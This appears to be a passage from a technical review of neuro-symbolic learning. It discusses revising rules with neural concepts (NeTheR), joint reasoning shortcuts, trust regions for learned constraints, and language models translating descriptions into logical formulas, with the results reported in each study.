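Towell and Shavlik report that their extracted rules closely reproduced the network's accuracy and were better than rules produced by earlier extraction methods or by methods that edit symbolic rules directly. They also call the rules "human comprehensible". But a rule can be accurate and readable even when one of its words has changed meaning.

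### Adding a learned concept to a rule

*Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeTheR, a system that edits the rules themselves. NeTheR starts with an imperfect formula for classifying examples and revises it one edit at a time. Each edit deletes a condition, adds a condition on the existing symbols, or adds a *neural concept*, a new network whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. Adding something with "or" makes the formula apply more often, and adding it with "and" makes it apply less often.

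Suppose the formula is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", but drivers also stopped for fallen trees. Adding "or N" to the formula can affect only the frames that it currently classifies as "go". NeTheR calls these frames the *influence set* and trains N on them. Some of them show fallen trees and are labelled "stop", so N can learn to recognise fallen trees.

Training a network for every possible position in the formula would take too long, so NeTheR estimates the benefit first. It calculates the F1 score that the formula would reach if N were right on the whole influence set (B) and if N were wrong on all of it (W). It then ranks the positions by

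(αB + (1 − α)W − R) / (√(α(1 − α)) × (B − W))

where R is the best F1 score available without a new network, and α measures how close earlier networks came to their best case. The formula adapts the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to measure extra return per unit of risk.

In the paper's worked example, the starting formula has an F1 score of 0.55. The more promising of two neural edits would give a score between 0.50 and 0.86, and the best ordinary edit would give 0.77. With α = 0.5, the expected score for the neural edit is 0.68, so NeTheR selects the ordinary edit. With α = 0.8, the expected score is 0.79, so NeTheR trains the network instead. It keeps an edit only if the score on validation data improves.

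Bocklandt and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, with 24 target formulas for each. They removed variables from each formula until its F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.9, then tried to repair it with NeTheR. The average gain was between 0.07 and 0.15 on every dataset. Networks trained without any formula mostly did worse than the damaged formulas, so imperfect rules were worth keeping.

In a second experiment, the starting formula was a decision tree learned from data. F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.16 on the six image datasets but fell by 0.03 to 0.10 on the three music or time-series datasets. Across both experiments, neural concepts raised the validation score on those three datasets by 0.14 but lowered the test score by 0.07. The image networks could build on a pre-trained model, whereas the others had to learn from scratch. Ordinary edits and deletions produced small average gains on both kinds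 of data.

The first experiment somewhat favours the method. The faults were all missing conditions, which NeTheR is built to add, and the limit on edits equalled the number of conditions removed. An engineer with a faulty rule would not know that number.

NeTheR also takes the existing symbols as given, which is risky when they come from a trained extractor. If "pedestrian" never fires, N can learn to recognise pedestrians. The score then rises, and the edit seems to have found a missing condition when the fault was in the extractor. Sorting a sample of violations first would prevent this mistake. Someone also has to look at the frames on which N fires to find out what it means. Bocklandt and colleagues acknowledge that they trade some interpretability of individual concepts for more expressive formulas.

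### When the concepts and the rules are both wrong

Some systems learn the concepts and the rules together. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) alternates between the two. After each round of network training, it gives the rule learner weighted examples that each link a combination of concepts to a label. If the system often misses the label 3 in an addition task, it adds weight against linking 3 to the combinations that currently produce it. If the network predicts a combination with high confidence, the system adds weight in favour of that combination's current label. The rule learner then searches for short rules that leave little weight unexplained.

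On tasks that included digit arithmetic, the network recognised concepts about as well as one with full concept supervision. But a network can be confident and wrong, and a short rule can still fit the data when the network merges two concepts. If the driving network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the shortest rule that fits is "stop if there is a red light". Removing pedestrians from the rule keeps every label correct and leaves no violation to review.

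Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, use the term *joint reasoning shortcut* for learned concepts and rules that together fit the labels as well as possible but are not equivalent to the true ones. Concepts and rules that differ from the true ones only in naming still count as equivalent, as when a network swaps the names of 0 and 1 and the learned rule swaps them back.

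In the main example, the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training set contains only even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs. A system can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct labels for the training pairs, which are 0, 0 and 1. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is wrong. The system's concepts can no longer distinguish a 3 from a 7, and its rule is subtraction instead of addition.

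Learning the rule also allows many more wrong solutions. For a version of this task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the system learns it.

Under the same assumptions as the theorem for fixed rules, the problem provably can't occur if no joint shortcut exists among extractors and rules that are always certain. Every system that fits the labels optimally then has the intended concepts and rules, up to renaming.

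Labelling only the concepts may not remove every shortcut. If two concepts always occur together in the data, a learned rule can use either one, even if the network recognises both perfectly. Training the rule on true concepts and their labels can fix the rule but leaves the ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues tested both kinds of supervision on the parity task, using a concept bottleneck model. The table gives F1 scores for the labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

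| Concepts labelled | Rule trained on true digits | Familiar kinds of pair | Even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Only the combination worked on the unseen pairs, and even then the learned rule scored just 0.69 on them when given the true digits, with large differences between runs. Reconstruction, entropy maximisation and contrastive learning didn't improve the concepts or the rule on this task, although contrastive learning reduced the merging of digits.

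Revising one part at a time is therefore safer. An engineer can check the concepts on annotated frames, freeze them, and only then let a program edit the rules.

### Keeping learned rules from collapsing

Learned rules can also fail by becoming trivial. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, learn rules that restrict how many variables in a chosen set may be true. For example, each Sudoku cell must contain exactly one of the nine digits. A rule such as "at least zero of these are true" excludes nothing. Several learned rules can also converge on the same constraint, leaving other constraints unlearned.

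To keep the rules apart, Li and colleagues use a *trust region*. Each rule starts from its own random point, and the loss penalises it for moving far away:

‖W(z; y) − b‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

Each row of W marks the variables one rule selects, z contains the concepts the network reads, y is the label, and b holds the target counts. W₀ is the random starting point, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A separate term pushes the entries of W towards 0 or 1.

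Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that two rules converge to the same rule. The bound is a product with one factor per variable, and a larger λ makes each factor smaller. With 20 variables and a factor of one quarter for each, the probability is at most about one in a trillion. But the theorem only limits duplicates, so the rules could all be different and still be wrong. A very large λ would also keep the rules close to their random starting points.

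The trust region greatly improved results on Sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits. The system learned from images of puzzles and their solutions, without labels for the digits. Without the trust region, it read 87.4% of the boards correctly but solved none. With it, the system read 95.5% correctly and solved 95.9%. Once duplicates were removed, the learned rules matched the 324 true ones exactly.

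Sudoku suits this method unusually well because all its rules have the form "exactly one". Li and colleagues note that their method favours such equalities and may overlook "at least one" rules unless the designer adds helper variables. "Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is an "at least one" rule. In a simulated path-planning task based on real street images, 32.8% of the planned paths led to a collision on one dataset and 57.8% on another. A network trained on labelled objects had somewhat lower collision rates, 28.3% and 52.9%.

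### Rules written by language models

A language model can also translate a written description into rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tested this on 18 tasks, using three open-weight models with 8 to 117 billion parameters. The models received the list of variables, so they didn't have to invent the concepts. A program then compared the combinations of values each formula allowed with those an expert's formula allowed.

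Given detailed descriptions, the models produced 41 usable formulas in 54 attempts. Of these, 37 were equivalent to the expert's, one was too strict, two were too loose, and one excluded valid combinations and admitted invalid ones. Given briefer descriptions, the models produced 40 usable formulas, but only 22 were equivalent to the expert's. Three were too strict, at least three were too loose, and most of the others were wrong in both directions. Stronger models may do better, but the drop suggests a careful description matters as much as the choice of model.

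The study then enforced the formulas with a constraint layer. The table compares the results for formulas that were only too loose or only too strict with the results of training on the expert's formula. Kand-Logic-2 is a variant of the task with shapes and colours.

| Task and description | Fault | Combinations allowed, relative to the expert's formula | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warcraft routes, detailed | too loose | 1.75 times | −0.01 and −0.03 |
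| CIFAR-10 photos, brief | too loose | about 19 times | −0.06 and −0.07 |
| Kand-Logic-2, detailed | too strict | 0.02 times | −0.11 |
| Kand-Logic-2, brief | too strict | 0.02 times | −0.26 and −0.36 |

The small differences mean little. On CIFAR-10, formulas equivalent to the expert's also lost 0.06 to 0.07, so the looseness apparently did no harm. On Sudoku, equivalent formulas from the brief descriptions lost 0.23 to 0.49, which can't be due to their logical content. On Kand-Logic-2, the losses of 0.26 and 0.36 are far larger than the 0.04 to 0.05 for equivalent formulas, so the strictness probably caused most of the loss.

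If a layer's formula is too strict, the layer gives some correct answers a probability of zero, and training cannot change that. If the formula is too loose, the network can still learn from the labels to avoid the invalid combinations the formula allows, but what it learns may not carry over to unfamiliar images, where the rule would have been most useful.

When the formulas were wrong in both directions, the layer also could not guarantee that outputs met the expert's requirements. On ROAD-R, with rules written from the brief description, 12%, 18% or 100% of outputs broke those requirements, depending on which model wrote the rules, even though the layer correctly enforced the formula it was given each time.

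The semantic loss makes a wrong formula less binding, but it also often fails to enforce a correct one. With formulas equivalent to the expert's, the share of outputs that satisfied the rules rose from 0.06 to 0.88–0.97 on the sushi rankings, but only from 0.11 to 0.23–0.42 on Sudoku and from 0.19 to 0.21–0.22 on Kand-Logic. The overly strict formula for Kand-Logic-2 lowered compliance from 0.66 to 0.42 because it penalised most of the combinations in the training labels.

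An engineer without an expert's formula can still test whether a formula is too strict or too loose. A program can check for excess strictness by applying the formula to the true concepts of annotated frames. Each frame that breaks it is either a label error or a real exception, and a reviewer can sort these as before. Someone who knows the domain can check for looseness by judging whether a random sample of the combinations the formula allows are possible. With the Warcraft formulas, 43% of the allowed combinations were invalid, so a sample of six would have had a 97% chance of including an invalid one.

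Asking a second language model to write the same rules is a weaker test. Two of the models wrote Warcraft formulas that allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as the expert's, so they may well have made the same mistake.
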